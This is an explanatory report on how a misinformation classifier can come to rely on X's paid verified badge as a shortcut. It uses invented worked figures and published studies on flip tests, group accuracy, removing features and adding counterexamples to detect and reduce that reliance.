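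X appealed the fine in February 2026, and a later agreement on other parts of the decision did not halt the appeal, according to AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). On 24 September, the United States asked the EU's General Court for permission to intervene on X's side. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) argues that the Commission overreached by pursuing American companies and Musk personally. The Commission said the next day that it was ready to defend its position in court, as Cook and Chan report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

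The decision's terms on data access may be more useful than its terms on the checkmark for measuring how much weight a badge deserves. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X agreed to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to stop forbidding them to collect it automatically, and that it has six months from July 2026 to do so. A board that advises the Commission judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. If the access works, researchers could draw random samples of posts from subscribers and non-subscribers and check how many are false.

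### What an old classifier does with a new badge

Suppose that selling badges changes who has one. In a new set of 5,000 true and 5,000 false posts, the badge appears on 20% of the true posts and 30% of the false ones. These numbers are invented, as were those for the original training set.

| | True posts | False posts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified account | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Unverified account | 4,000 | 3,500 |
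| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The correct badge weight is now ln(0.20 ÷ 0.30), or about −0.4, so a badge is weak evidence that a post is false. The old classifier still adds 3.0, so it overestimates the odds that a verified post is true by a factor of thirty.

The old classifier gives the false claim about a toxin in the tap water a 0.73 probability of being true and lets the post through. With the correct weight, the probability would be 0.08.

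The old classifier also treats unverified accounts unfairly. A missing badge should now count slightly in a post's favour, by ln(0.80 ÷ 0.70), or about 0.1, but the classifier subtracts 0.5. An unverified post with neutral wording has a 53% chance of being true in the new data, but the classifier puts it at 38% and flags it.

The classifier that passes every verified post and judges the rest by their text drops from 83.2% accuracy on the old posts to 70% on the new ones. It gets 1,000 of the 2,500 new verified posts right and 6,000 of the 7,500 unverified ones. The text-only classifier stays at 80% if the wording of true and false posts has not also changed.

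A developer who kept using the old test set would still see 83.2%.

### The case for judging a post by its source

People routinely consider who is speaking, and they are often right to. If the tap-water warning comes from a water company that has issued accurate warnings for years, that is a good reason to believe it. A classifier that ignores the source loses this evidence, and in the figures above its accuracy is 3.2 percentage points lower as long as the old pattern holds.

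Researchers who use account features make a similar argument. Singhal and colleagues included verified status, account age and follower count because these indicate whether an account is well established, active or anonymous, which might help in judging how trustworthy it is. Wu and Hooi's Publisher Style Aggregation goes further by summarising what a publisher has written before.

Using sources is also practical, because nobody can check millions of posts one at a time. Yang and colleagues labelled links by website rather than by article. They call this approach necessary but not ideal, because some links to unreliable sites lead to accurate information.

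Shahi and colleagues object that labels based on sources misclassify falsehoods from mainstream outlets that are usually reliable, and miss falsehoods from individuals and from websites too new to be on any list. Vosoughi and colleagues likewise treated any claim on Twitter as news, whoever made it, and let fact-checkers decide whether it was true.

The objection is strongest for the posts that a misinformation classifier most needs to catch. When a trusted source makes a serious mistake, or a hacker takes over its account, the source's reputation makes the falsehood more convincing. A classifier that relies on that reputation will misclassify the same posts that mislead the public.

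Part of this dispute comes from using the word "source" for both an account's badge and its record, meaning what it has said before and how much of that proved true. *The Gateway Pundit* had a badge but a poor rating for factual reporting, so the badge would have led a classifier to rate its posts as more credible, and the record would have led it to rate them as less credible. There are good reasons to use an account's record, but they do little to justify using its badge.

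How a badge should count also depends on what the classifier is for. If a platform uses it to choose which posts human fact-checkers read first, a badge could reasonably move a post up the queue, even if it makes the post more likely to be true, because posts from verified accounts spread so widely. If the classifier removes posts automatically, treating a badge as evidence that a post is true penalises people for not being famous or, on X today, for not paying.

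Some mistakes also do more harm than others. In the earlier comparison, passing every verified post cleared 400 true posts that the text-only classifier had wrongly flagged, but it also let through 80 false ones that the text-only classifier had caught. Accuracy improves because the classifier gets 320 more posts right overall. But if each of those false posts attracts 30 reposts, the change also leads to 2,400 extra reposts of falsehoods. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what the posts say, and the answer might be different for a health warning than for a football rumour.

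### How to decide whether a cue is spurious

A correlation that hurts accuracy after the data shifts was clearly spurious, but by then it has already caused harm. Developers can better judge a cue in advance by checking why it correlates with the truth, whether the correlation holds in other settings, and how easily someone could fake the cue.

**Causal relevance.** Under the strictest form of this test, a cue is relevant only if changing it would change whether the claim is true. The badge fails because giving an account a checkmark does not affect the water supply. The account's record and the wording of the post also fail, so a classifier limited to cues that pass would have almost nothing to use.

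A verified badge can be indirectly linked to accuracy if something else produces both. For instance, a newsroom with editors may make fewer mistakes and also become prominent enough to earn a badge under the old scheme. Under the paid scheme, the badge depends mainly on willingness to pay, which has no obvious connection with accuracy. If badges and true posts are correlated only because researchers took their true posts from verified accounts, the correlation has no cause outside the dataset.

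If a cue reflects something lasting, its weight should be similar across platforms, topics and dates. The rough weights from the studies above range from about −1.9 to 0.7, but much of that variation comes from how the researchers chose and counted accounts, so it does not prove that the link between badges and truth is unstable. The sale of badges is better evidence of instability, because it changed the rule for getting a badge without changing anyone's honesty.

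Developers can test whether the link between badges and accuracy is stable by calculating the badge weight separately for each event, platform and year in their data. If the weight changes sign, the badge may not be a reliable signal of whether a post is true. Similar weights across past events are less reassuring if all those events came before a change in the verification rules.

Someone who wants a false post to pass a classifier will use whichever cue is easiest to fake. Under the old scheme, a badge required prominence or a stolen account. On X, it now requires an eligible account and a subscription. If the badge has a weight of 3.0, subscribing multiplies the classifier's estimated odds that a post is true by about twenty. The classifier would also give people who spread falsehoods a new reason to subscribe, and the badge would become a weaker sign of truth as more of them did.

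Wording alone is an unreliable sign that a post is true, because anyone can easily rewrite a false claim in the style of an official bulletin. A long record of accurate posts is much harder to fake, although someone could buy or steal an account that already has one.

The paid badge does poorly on all three tests. The case for the old identity badge is stronger, because prominence and careful reporting sometimes go together, but the link looks weak in the fact-checked data. A source's record is the best of these signals to use in a classifier, as long as developers check the record itself and keep it up to date.

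An identity badge could still help a classifier use such a record. Anyone can name an account after a health ministry, so the classifier should apply the ministry's record only to an account confirmed as genuine. X's checkmark no longer provides that confirmation. Even a perfect identity check would not have caught the false tweet about explosions at the White House, because it came from the Associated Press's real account.

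## How can one tell whether a classifier relies on the badge?

Developers can check whether the training data makes the badge a useful shortcut, compare the classifier's errors on verified and unverified posts, switch the badge on or off, or change the data around it. They cannot detect reliance on the badge from overall accuracy, because that reliance usually raises accuracy. No published study appears to have run all four tests on a misinformation classifier that receives a verified badge, so the badge figures below come from the invented training set, and most of the published results concern other cues.

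### Training on the badge alone

The quickest test is to train a classifier on the badge alone. With the invented training set, it would label every verified post true and every unverified post false. It would be right about the 2,000 true verified posts and the 4,900 false unverified ones, or 69% of the total. Guessing would score 50%, so the badge reveals a good deal about the labels.

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, ran the same kind of test on ISOT, a widely used collection of 21,417 genuine and 23,481 fake news articles on which researchers often report accuracy above 99%. Each article has a subject label, such as "politicsNews" or "left-news", and no label appears on both genuine and fake articles. A classifier that saw only this label got every test article right. Any experiment that includes the subject label as an input therefore cannot show whether a classifier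 can judge an article from its text.

A high score on this test proves that the data offers a shortcut, but not that a particular classifier uses it.

A classifier can give the badge a large weight even when a classifier that uses only the badge scores low. Suppose badges were ten times rarer, appearing on 4% of true posts and 0.2% of false ones. The badge would still be twenty times as common on true posts, so its weight would still be 3.0. But a classifier that used only the badge would score just 51.9%, because about 98% of posts would have no badge and its accuracy on those would be barely above chance.

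### Comparing the four groups

Developers can also calculate the finished classifier's accuracy separately for each combination of badge and truth. This reveals the classifier that passes every verified post, even though its overall accuracy is high.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report a gap of this kind in a classifier of toxic comments. Its average accuracy was 92.6%, but when they divided the comments by toxicity and the demographic group mentioned, accuracy in the worst group was only 59.0%.

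False posts from verified accounts are the most important group to test, but they are also the rarest, which makes it hard to measure precisely how many of them a classifier catches. If it correctly flags 40 of 100 such posts, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. If it flags 4 of 10, the margin is about thirty points.

A classifier can also score low on false posts from verified accounts for reasons other than the badge. Those posts may be better written than other false posts, in which case a classifier trained without the badge would also do poorly on them. Developers can check for this by comparing the score with that of a text-only classifier trained on the same posts.

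UNMASK, a system for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, includes a screening test that makes the group comparison more formal. It works like this:

1. Choose a cue and the label that usually accompanies it, such as the badge and "true".
2. Select the examples that have the cue but carry the opposite label. For the badge, these are false posts from verified accounts.
3. Count how often the classifier still predicts the cue's usual label.
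4. Calculate how often it predicts that label when the cue is absent. For the badge, the fairest comparison is with false posts from unverified accounts.
5. Use a statistical test, the one-sided two-proportion z-test, to check whether the rate with the cue is higher than chance would explain.

Suppose a classifier passes 60 of the 100 false posts from verified accounts (60%) and 980 of the 4,900 from unverified accounts (20%). The difference is almost ten times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

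The classifier could still be responding to better writing rather than to the badge. Ravuru and Srivastava accept that their screening test cannot establish cause, so they follow it with a test that changes the cue.

### Switching only the badge

The flip test changes the badge on a post, keeps everything else the same, and runs the classifier again. Two numbers summarise the result:

flip effect = log-odds of "true" with the badge − log-odds of "true" without it

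flip rate = posts whose verdict changes ÷ posts tested

In the worked example, the flip effect is 3.5 on every post, more than the badge weight of 3.0, because gaining a badge also removes the 0.5 penalty for not having one. A change of 3.5 is enough to change the verdict on the false claim about the tap water.

The badge changes the verdict only for posts whose text contributes between −3.0 and 0.5 to the score. If the text of most posts contributed an amount outside this range, the flip rate would be low even though the badge shifted every post's score by 3.5. Developers should therefore report both the flip rate and the score shift.

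UNMASK includes a version of this test for cues in the wording, which is harder because removing a word can change a sentence's meaning. A language model made a small edit to remove the cue without changing the correct label, and a second model checked the edit. The researchers audited 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. They then measured how much each edit lowered the probability of the cue's usual label.

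The main experiment used two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. UNMASK found ten cues that correlated with the labels, such as many shared words or a negation in the second sentence. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six.

When the first sentence contained an absolute word such as "always" and the second contained "never" or "no", the odds of the cue's usual label rose about tenfold, yet neither model relied on this cue. A large badge weight calculated from the training data is therefore a reason to test a classifier, but it cannot replace the test. Because BERT and RoBERTa differed, developers should also repeat the test whenever they change models.

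On toxic comments, both models relied on all ten cues that UNMASK found. Ravuru and Srivastava then used nine of these cues to build balanced groups, on which they retrained BERT's final layer. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

Their results on film reviews are harder to interpret. UNMASK tested 13 sentiment cues in two collections and found that BERT relied on none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this correct because sentiment words are central to the task, not a shortcut. But an edit that keeps a review positive must leave or add other positive words. BERT could rely heavily on "wonderful" and still classify the review as positive when "superb" replaces it. When several cues carry the same information, changing one may have no effect.

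The badge is much easier to switch than a word because it is a single 1 or 0. But switching it can create an account unlike any in the training data, such as a health ministry with five million followers and no badge. The classifier's output for such an account may be poor evidence of how it classifies real ones.

An average can also hide large effects in opposite directions. If the badge pushes health warnings towards "true" by 3.0 and celebrity gossip towards "false" by 3.0, the average over equal numbers of each is zero. Separate results for each topic would show both effects.

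A flip effect is not necessarily a mistake, because a well-calibrated classifier will also have one if verified accounts are more accurate. The flip test measures how much the badge affects a verdict, and developers need other evidence to decide how much it should.

### Removing the badge and retraining

One can also delete the badge from the data, train a new classifier and compare its accuracy with the original's. In the earlier comparison, deleting the badge lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 80%.

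When a classifier is retrained without the badge, the drop in accuracy shows how much the badge adds to the remaining inputs, not how much the original classifier used it. If follower count can take the badge's place, accuracy may not drop at all. The new classifier would then pass the same false posts as the old one, and the developers might wrongly conclude that the badge had never mattered.

Verma's work on ISOT shows that a classifier can still score highly after revealing cues are removed. Even without the subject label, a simple classifier that read the headline and body had an F1 score of 0.9935. F1 combines the share of fake articles that a classifier catches with the share of its "fake" verdicts that are right. Verma then removed the name "Reuters", which appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles and almost none of the fake ones. Verma also removed duplicates, because 19% of the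 test articles had exact copies in the training set. The score fell only to 0.9814.

The score was still 0.926 after the thousand most telling words were also deleted. All the genuine articles came from one news agency and shared its house style. The telling words have no bearing on whether a story is true; they included "said" and the names of weekdays on the genuine side, and "video" and "featured image" on the fake side.

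In *SoK*, a review of misinformation detection, Xiao and Mayer (2023) tested how well an existing system for rating whole news websites worked with some of its inputs removed. The system, which Baly and others published in 2018, combined text from each site's articles and Wikipedia page with information about its social media accounts, web address and traffic. In 11 of 12 tests, the system did about as well with the text alone as with all its inputs.

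The test shows only that the information other than the text was unnecessary. The full system could still have been using that information, so Xiao and Mayer go a little too far in suggesting that the system was in effect a text classifier.

### Reversing the usual pattern

The harshest test uses a set in which posts from verified accounts are more likely to be false than posts from unverified ones. Swapping the true and false counts in the invented set gives 100 true and 2,000 false posts from verified accounts, and 4,900 true and 3,000 false posts from unverified ones. The table compares three classifiers on the original and reversed sets, assuming that the text is equally informative in every group.

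| Classifier | Accuracy on the original set | Accuracy on the reversed set |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the badge | 69% | 31% |
| Uses only the text | 80% | 80% |
| Passes every verified post and judges the rest by text | 83.2% | 64.2% |

A developer with only 100 false posts from verified accounts can still build a reversed set of 500 posts in the same proportions as the larger set. It would contain those 100 posts, 5 true posts from verified accounts, and 245 true and 150 false posts from unverified accounts. The developer must keep all 500 out of training, which is a real drawback when false posts from verified accounts are scarce.

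The reversed set also needs the same overall balance of true and false posts as the original, because a change in that balance can lower the score by itself. In another experiment, Verma trained classifiers on some ISOT subjects and tested them on others. The F1 score of the best simple classifier fell from 0.99 to 0.81, but the share of fake articles had also fallen, from 46% to 12%. With the original balance restored, the score was 0.94, so most of the drop came from the change in proportions.

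A larger model, DistilBERT (a compact version of BERT), did much worse on the new subjects. It scored 0.999 on held-out articles from the old subjects but 0.26 on the new ones, and 0.69 after Verma restored the balance. A developer who tested only on the old subjects would have had no warning. Verma concludes that the larger model had learned the publishers' styles more thoroughly. But Verma tested only one such model, and its scores on new subjects varied between training runs.

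Splitting the articles by date barely affected the results, because the publishers kept their styles throughout the period.

Finally, Verma tested the ISOT classifiers on LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements that fact-checkers had rated. All the classifiers did worse than a program that always answered "real", which would have been right 56% of the time. Length may explain part of the failure, since the statements average 18 words, compared with about 415 for the ISOT articles. Even so, the classifiers probably hadn't learned much about truth, despite scoring 99% on ISOT.

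A reversed set deliberately exaggerates the problem. It shows how badly a classifier could fail if verified accounts became unreliable, but it also lowers the score of a classifier that gives the badge only the weight it deserves. It is therefore unsuitable for predicting everyday accuracy.

### Rewriting true stories as false ones

Xiao and Mayer edited news articles so that their source no longer indicated whether they were true. They tested a neural network that Nasir and others had trained on the ISOT dataset, where every genuine article came from Reuters. They collected 100 recent articles from Reuters and 100 from *The New York Times*, then made half of each set false by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics, while keeping the house style the same.

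The network's accuracy on the half-altered sets was 50.7% for Reuters and 49.2% for the *Times*, no better than guessing. It accepted 73.5% of the false *Times* articles but only 2% of the false Reuters ones.

The Reuters results are puzzling if style drives the verdict, because a network that treated Reuters style as a sign of truth should have accepted the false Reuters articles. Xiao and Mayer also report that the network rejected every true article in the half-altered Reuters set, although it had correctly classified 73% of the unaltered Reuters articles. These two figures are hard to reconcile. The chance-level accuracy is more dependable, and it suggests that the network could not detect a changed fact when the style gave no clue.

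Developers could test whether a classifier relies on the badge by rewriting true posts from verified accounts as false ones, keeping the account and style the same. This would produce more test cases for the rarest group, false posts from verified accounts, though invented falsehoods may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

Few researchers run demanding tests. Xiao and Mayer reviewed 248 papers on detecting misinformation and found that fewer than 10% tested their methods on current data, and fewer than 5% in real time. Among the papers that reported performance, about 70% claimed more than 80% accuracy on at least one task. Of the methods that assessed individual claims, about 60% relied on stand-ins for truth, such as writing style, the reputation of the source or other people's replies.

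### What researchers have found about account features

Published evidence on account features is mixed, and none of it settles how classifiers use the badge.

In *GCAN*, Lu and Li (2020) built a neural network that classifies a tweet using its text and the accounts that retweeted it. The network receives ten features of each account, including its follower count and whether it is verified. It assigns attention weights to the retweeters and to the words of the tweet, which Lu and Li present as explanations of its predictions. In their examples, the network reportedly flagged unverified users as suspicious.

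This is weak evidence that the network relied on the badge. Most Twitter accounts were unverified, so most of the highlighted accounts would probably have been unverified even if the network had ignored the badge. The weights also apply to whole accounts, and the network blends the ten measurements before it calculates attention, so a high weight can't show which measurement mattered. Switching the verified field for the highlighted accounts would be a more direct test.

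In a study of fake photographs from Hurricane Sandy in 2012, however, facts about the account were little help to classifiers. In *Faking Sandy*, Gupta, Lamba and colleagues trained classifiers to separate tweets with fake images from tweets with real ones, using equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right about half the time. With seven facts about the account, including verified status, a decision tree reached only 53% accuracy and naive Bayes, another simple method, reached 56%. With features of the tweet itself, the decision tree reached almost 98%, and adding the account features lowered its accuracy by one percentage point.

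In their survey of the field, *False Information on Web and Social Media*, Kumar and Shah (2018) take this as a sign that what a tweet says matters more than who posts it. But 86% of the tweets with fake images were retweets, so the classifier was mostly classifying tweets from people who had passed an image on. The study provides much less evidence about the accounts that first posted one.

The repeated tweets probably also made the text look more useful than it was. The fake set contained only eight different images, and copies of the same tweet could end up in both the training and test data. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may explain their high accuracy. If few of the accounts had badges, the badge could have had a large weight without raising the 53% by much, as in the example with rarer badges.

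Kumar and Shah also describe a study of hoax articles on Wikipedia in which information about the author was very useful. A classifier given only facts about each article's creator, such as how long ago they had registered and how many edits they had made, had an AUC of 0.90, meaning it would rank a random hoax as more suspicious than a random genuine article 90% of the time. These facts about creators describe what they have done on Wikipedia, so they are closer to a track record than to a badge.

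Xiao and Mayer examined a different kind of account classifier, TrollMagnifier, which looks for Reddit accounts that behave like known Russian trolls. It uses six counts of an account's interactions with those trolls. Only one, the number of comments on posts where trolls had also commented, consistently gave accuracy above 60%, and most of the others did no better than chance. The system therefore depended mainly on one count, though it appeared to draw on a broad pattern of behaviour. An innocent user who commented on popular posts could resemble a troll by that measure.

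### Why a low importance score does not clear a classifier

An importance score measures how much a classifier uses an input. In *Hate is in the air! But where?*, Miró-Llinares, Moneva and Esteve (2018) report a score of 0.00 for verified status, which suggests that their classifier ignored the badge when predicting hate speech, though they didn't test it on misinformation. They had collected about 200,000 tweets after the London Bridge terrorist attack of June 2017.

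Even for hate speech, the importance score is weak evidence of how much the model relies on verified status. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts tweets through a series of tests, such as whether an account has more than 1,000 followers, and the importance score is the share of those tests that use a given input. A tree can test follower count repeatedly with different cut-offs, but testing verified status a second time on the same tweets adds nothing. Miró-Llinares and colleagues suggest that this kind of bias probably lowered the scores of their yes-or-no inputs.

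The account model was also poor. Only 3% of the tweets that it labelled as hate speech really were.

A larger problem is that the model also received each account's follower count (importance 0.14) and the number of public lists that included the account (0.12). Paul and colleagues found that profile data can reveal which accounts are verified, so the model could treat those accounts differently without using the badge itself.

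Suppose that every verified account has more than 100,000 followers and no unverified account does. A classifier could then divide the weight between the badge and the follower count in any way without changing its predictions for real posts, just as it could with the badge and an official writing style. However, the results of the flip test would vary greatly depending on how the weight was divided.

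| Where the classifier puts the weight | Effect of switching only the badge | Effect of switching the badge and follower count together |
|---|---|---|
| All on the badge | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Half on each | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| All on follower count | 0 | 3.5 |

A classifier that relied only on follower count would have a badge importance and a flip effect of zero. It would still pass the false post about the tap water when it came from a verified account.

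To deal with this, developers can take a false post from an unverified account, replace all its account fields with those of a real verified account, and check whether the verdict changes. Using a real profile avoids unlikely combinations, such as a famous newspaper with no followers. If swapping the whole profile changes many more verdicts than swapping the badge alone, the classifier is probably using other fields as substitutes for the badge. It may be right to use some of them, since an account's age, for example, could provide evidence of its reliability that the badge does not.

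Swapping the profile will not detect a classifier that recognises official accounts by their writing style, because the text stays the same. Accuracy on false posts from verified accounts will still be low, whichever cue is responsible. Developers should therefore measure this accuracy first, then use the flip test and the profile swap to look for the cause.

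## Do more varied training examples reduce the reliance?

More varied training examples make a classifier rely less on the badge only if they change how often the badge appears on true and false posts. In the invented training set, adding 400 false posts from verified accounts cuts the badge weight roughly in half, while adding 10,000 ordinary posts does not change it.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether more varied training examples reduce a classifier's reliance on the verified badge. The badge figures below are therefore calculated, and the experimental results come from other cues, such as the vocabulary of a post or a copyright tag on a photograph.

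### Five kinds of variety

Developers who want more varied training data could add any of these:

- posts about new topics and events, such as an election in a collection that covered only a pandemic
- false posts from verified accounts, which break the pattern that a badge means truth
- true posts from unverified accounts, which break the pattern that a missing badge means falsehood
- paired copies, in which a post appears a second time with its badge switched and its label unchanged
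- posts that a language model has written or reworded

The table shows how some of these additions change the invented training set of 5,000 true and 5,000 false posts. The probabilities account for any change in the overall balance of true and false posts, with the evidence from the text held constant.

| Change to the training set | Badge weight | P(true) for the tap-water claim from a verified account | P(true) for a neutrally worded post from an unverified account |
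|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Add 10,000 posts with the same badge proportions | 3.00 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Add 400 false posts from verified accounts | 1.46 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Add 3,170 false posts from verified accounts | 0 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Replace 1,900 false unverified posts with false verified ones | 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Add 1,900 true posts from unverified accounts | 2.67 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
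| Add a paired copy of one post in ten, chosen at random | 1.36 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Add a paired copy of every post | 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Adding posts on new topics doesn't make the verified badge less predictive if the badge is as common among the new true and false posts as it was among the old ones. Doubling the training set this way puts the badge on 4,000 of 10,000 true posts and 200 of 10,000 false ones, which is still 40% against 2%. Using a language model to reword every post while keeping its badge and label also leaves these rates unchanged. Either method may still help the classifier learn to read text better.

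Adding new topics can even increase the classifier's reliance on the badge. If the developers take 5,000 new true posts from official accounts and 5,000 new false ones from unverified accounts, the badge will appear on 70% of true posts and 1% of false ones, and its weight will rise to 4.2. Wu and Hooi found a similar link between sources and labels in benchmarks that combined several collections.

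### How many counterexamples it takes

Adding *x* false posts from verified accounts changes the weight as follows:

badge weight = ln(0.40 ÷ ((100 + *x*) ÷ (5,000 + *x*)))

With 400 additions, verified accounts supply 500 of 5,400 false posts, or 9.3%. The badge is then 4.3 times as common on true posts as on false ones, which gives it a weight of 1.46. False posts now slightly outnumber true ones, so the starting log-odds are ln(5,000 ÷ 5,400), or about −0.08. The total for the tap-water claim is −2.0 + 1.46 − 0.08 = −0.62, so P(true) falls to 0.35 and the classifier flags the post.

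Adding 171 counterexamples would have changed that verdict. The first counterexamples have the largest effect because there were so few to begin with. The first 100 lower the weight by about 0.7, but lowering it from 1.46 to zero takes almost 2,800 more.

Adding that many false posts also makes about 62% of the training set false, so the classifier gives any neutrally worded post a 38% chance of being true, with or without a badge. Replacing 1,900 of the false posts from unverified accounts with false posts from verified accounts avoids this by keeping the two classes equal. Verified accounts then supply 2,000 of the 5,000 posts in each class.

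Adding 1,900 true posts from unverified accounts raises the score of a neutral unverified post from 0.38 to 0.50, so a missing badge no longer lowers the score. The tap-water claim from a verified account still gets 0.73, because verified posts in the training data are still true twenty times as often as they are false. Bringing the badge weight to zero with these posts alone would take 95,000 of them. To fix both errors, a developer could add 1,900 true posts from unverified accounts and 1,900 false posts from verified accounts, which removes the weight and keeps the classes equal.

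Adding a copy of every post with the opposite badge status reduces the classifier's weight on the badge to exactly zero. The 3,000 true posts without a badge gain copies with one, and the 2,000 with a badge gain copies without one. As a result, 5,000 of the 10,000 true posts now have a badge, as do 5,000 of the 10,000 false posts.

Paired copies also balance the badge within every topic and wording. The collected counterexamples balance it only overall, so a network could still learn to treat the badge as a sign of accuracy on some topics and of misinformation on others. The drawback of copying every post is that the badge then carries no information, and deleting the field would achieve the same thing with less work. Copying only some posts preserves some of the badge's weight, which may suit a developer who thinks the badge should count a little.

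Lowering the badge's weight can also do harm. Suppose that when the classifier is in use, verified posts are still true twenty times as often as they are false. Then 73% of verified posts worded like the tap-water claim will be true, but the classifier trained with 400 extra counterexamples will flag all of them. The comparisons of real accounts, which gave badge weights far below 3.0, make this risk look smaller.

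### Where the counterexamples would come from

False posts from verified accounts are not hard to find, although a single dataset rarely contains thousands of them. *Characterizing Political Fake News in Twitter by its Meta-Data* (2017) counts 82 accounts that posted fake news in its sample, 34 of them verified. Shahi and colleagues collected pandemic tweets that included false or partly false posts from 858 verified accounts. That is more than twice the 400 in the example, but less than half of the 1,900 needed for a full replacement.

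These posts also deserve priority because they draw more engagement. Shahi found that misinformation from verified accounts received more than twice as many retweets and almost three times as many likes as other misinformation.

Developers can also make counterexamples by copying 400 false posts from unverified accounts and adding a badge to each copy. This changes the badge weight as much as 400 real counterexamples would, because the formula uses only the counts of badges and labels. But false posts from a newspaper or a ministry may read quite differently from those of anonymous accounts, and a classifier can learn that wording only from real examples. Counting each of the 100 existing counterexamples five times also gives the same weight, but adds no new wording.

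Both of the collections with many verified accounts date from before X sold badges. They would be poor examples of what paying subscribers post.

### Evidence from bot and rumour detection

The closest work is on bot detection, the task of telling automated accounts from people. Bot detectors often receive verified status as an input, and *Bot Meets Shortcut* (Zheng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier criticism by Cresci and others that some detectors exploit it.

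Merging datasets is one way to make the training data more varied. *BotPercent* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2023) merged several public datasets, covering about 1.2 million accounts, because detectors trained on a single dataset tend to overfit to certain types of bot and generalise poorly to new communities. It estimated the share of bots in ten Twitter communities more accurately than existing detectors. But it also combined models that use account features, text and follower networks, so we can't tell from the results what the varied data contributed. By the arithmetic above, merging would reduce reliance on the badge only if it added enough verified bots.

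A real dataset can have a gap as large as the invented one. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, used 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts, in which 46% of the humans and about 1% of the bots had a badge. By the same formula, the badge weight for "human" would be about 3.8. Reducing that weight to zero would take roughly 870 additional verified bots, but the dataset has only 1,045 bots in total.

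Katyal argues that account features are a safer basis for detection than text because a bot's operator can easily rewrite its posts. In one test, rewriting the posts lowered the AUC of a text classifier from 0.842 to 0.785 and left that of the account classifier essentially unchanged, as expected, because the rewriting changed none of the account classifier's inputs. A fair test of account features would give some of the bots verification badges, which operators can now buy on X.

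*Improving the Robustness of Rumor Detection Models with Metadata-Augmented Evasive Rumor Datasets* (2025) is closer in subject. Leading rumour detectors lost up to 29.5% of their accuracy on rumours designed to evade them, and adding such rumours to the training data raised accuracy by up to 14.62%. Both figures are maximums and may come from different detectors. They also cover evasive rumours in general, so they do not show whether any detector came to rely less on the verified badge.

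### Variety that leaves the cue in place

Experiments on text and images support the arithmetic's main conclusion that new examples help when they break the link between the cue and the label, but do little otherwise.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, gave misinformation detectors an artificial cue to learn. They used a language model to rewrite posts so that, for instance, false posts had simple words and true ones had complex words. They then reversed the pairing in the test posts. They repeated this with other cues on 16 collections of true and false claims.

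They then tried to recover the lost accuracy by having a language model rewrite the posts again, paraphrasing them, summarising them, or making the cue neutral, for example by removing strong emotion. The table gives the average accuracy of DISC, a detector designed to resist misleading cues. DISC scored 78.4% without any artificial cue.

| Artificial cue | No repair | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral version |
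|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple or complex words | 6.8% | 63.9% | 45.7% | 49.7% |
| Formal or informal tone | 9.0% | 55.3% | 56.4% | 57.4% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 8.9% | 14.4% | 40.0% | 36.1% |

An accuracy of 6.8% is far worse than guessing, because the detector had learned the vocabulary rule so well that it used it even on posts where the rule was reversed. The sentiment cue had a similar effect on another detector, DeBERTa. After training to detect misinformation, DeBERTa was also up to 26.7% better at classifying sentiment in unrelated collections.

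Paraphrasing recovered about four-fifths of the lost accuracy when the cue was vocabulary, but less than a tenth when it was sentiment, probably because a paraphrase of an angry post is still angry. Summarising worked much better than paraphrasing when the cue was sentiment. Combining two kinds of rewriting helped further. On tweets about vaccines, DeBERTa scored 44.8% with neutral versions alone and 69.2% when the team also summarised them.

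Paraphrasing slightly lowered DISC's score when there was no real cue to remove. The language model also generated imitations of young and elderly authors, but expert annotators could barely tell the two groups apart. With this failed cue, DISC scored 73.7% without paraphrasing and 71.7% with it.

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with images in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. They trained classifiers on five kinds of picture with a misleading cue. In one, the task was to recognise smiling faces, and a copyright tag in the corner usually appeared with one of the answers. They measured average group accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracies for the four combinations of answer and cue. This mean can be high even when accuracy in one group is low.

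One remedy was to use an image generator to make random variations of the training pictures, without targeting the classifier's mistakes. This changed nothing on three of the five datasets. It raised accuracy from 51.3% to 63.1% on the smiling faces and from 51.1% to 54.9% on simple pictures of squares.

The other remedy looked for the classifier's mistakes and turned them into training examples:

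1. Take a picture and alter it until the classifier changes its answer.
2. Ask a teacher, who may be a person or another program, whether the relevant feature has really changed.
3. If it has not, add the altered picture to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier and repeat.

For example, if removing the copyright tag alone changes the classifier's prediction from smiling to serious, the altered picture is added to the training data, still labelled as smiling. These targeted examples raised accuracy to 79.6% on the smiling faces and 94.5% on the squares. They helped much less on pictures of hair colour, where the misleading cue was the person's sex, raising accuracy from 72.7% to 79.1%.

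The main results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the teacher was usually a program that Bender and colleagues had trained on extra data without the misleading correlation. Developers with a real problem would not normally have such data. Bender and colleagues also tested a human teacher on the squares, and that improved the classifier too.

### How much lost accuracy comes back

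The large recovery in *Truth over Tricks* is weaker evidence for adding examples than it seems. The team rewrote posts before both training and prediction, so the detector never received the cue in its original form. The equivalent for a badge would be to blank out the verified field everywhere. This tests whether removing a cue works, but not whether a classifier can learn to ignore a cue that is still present.

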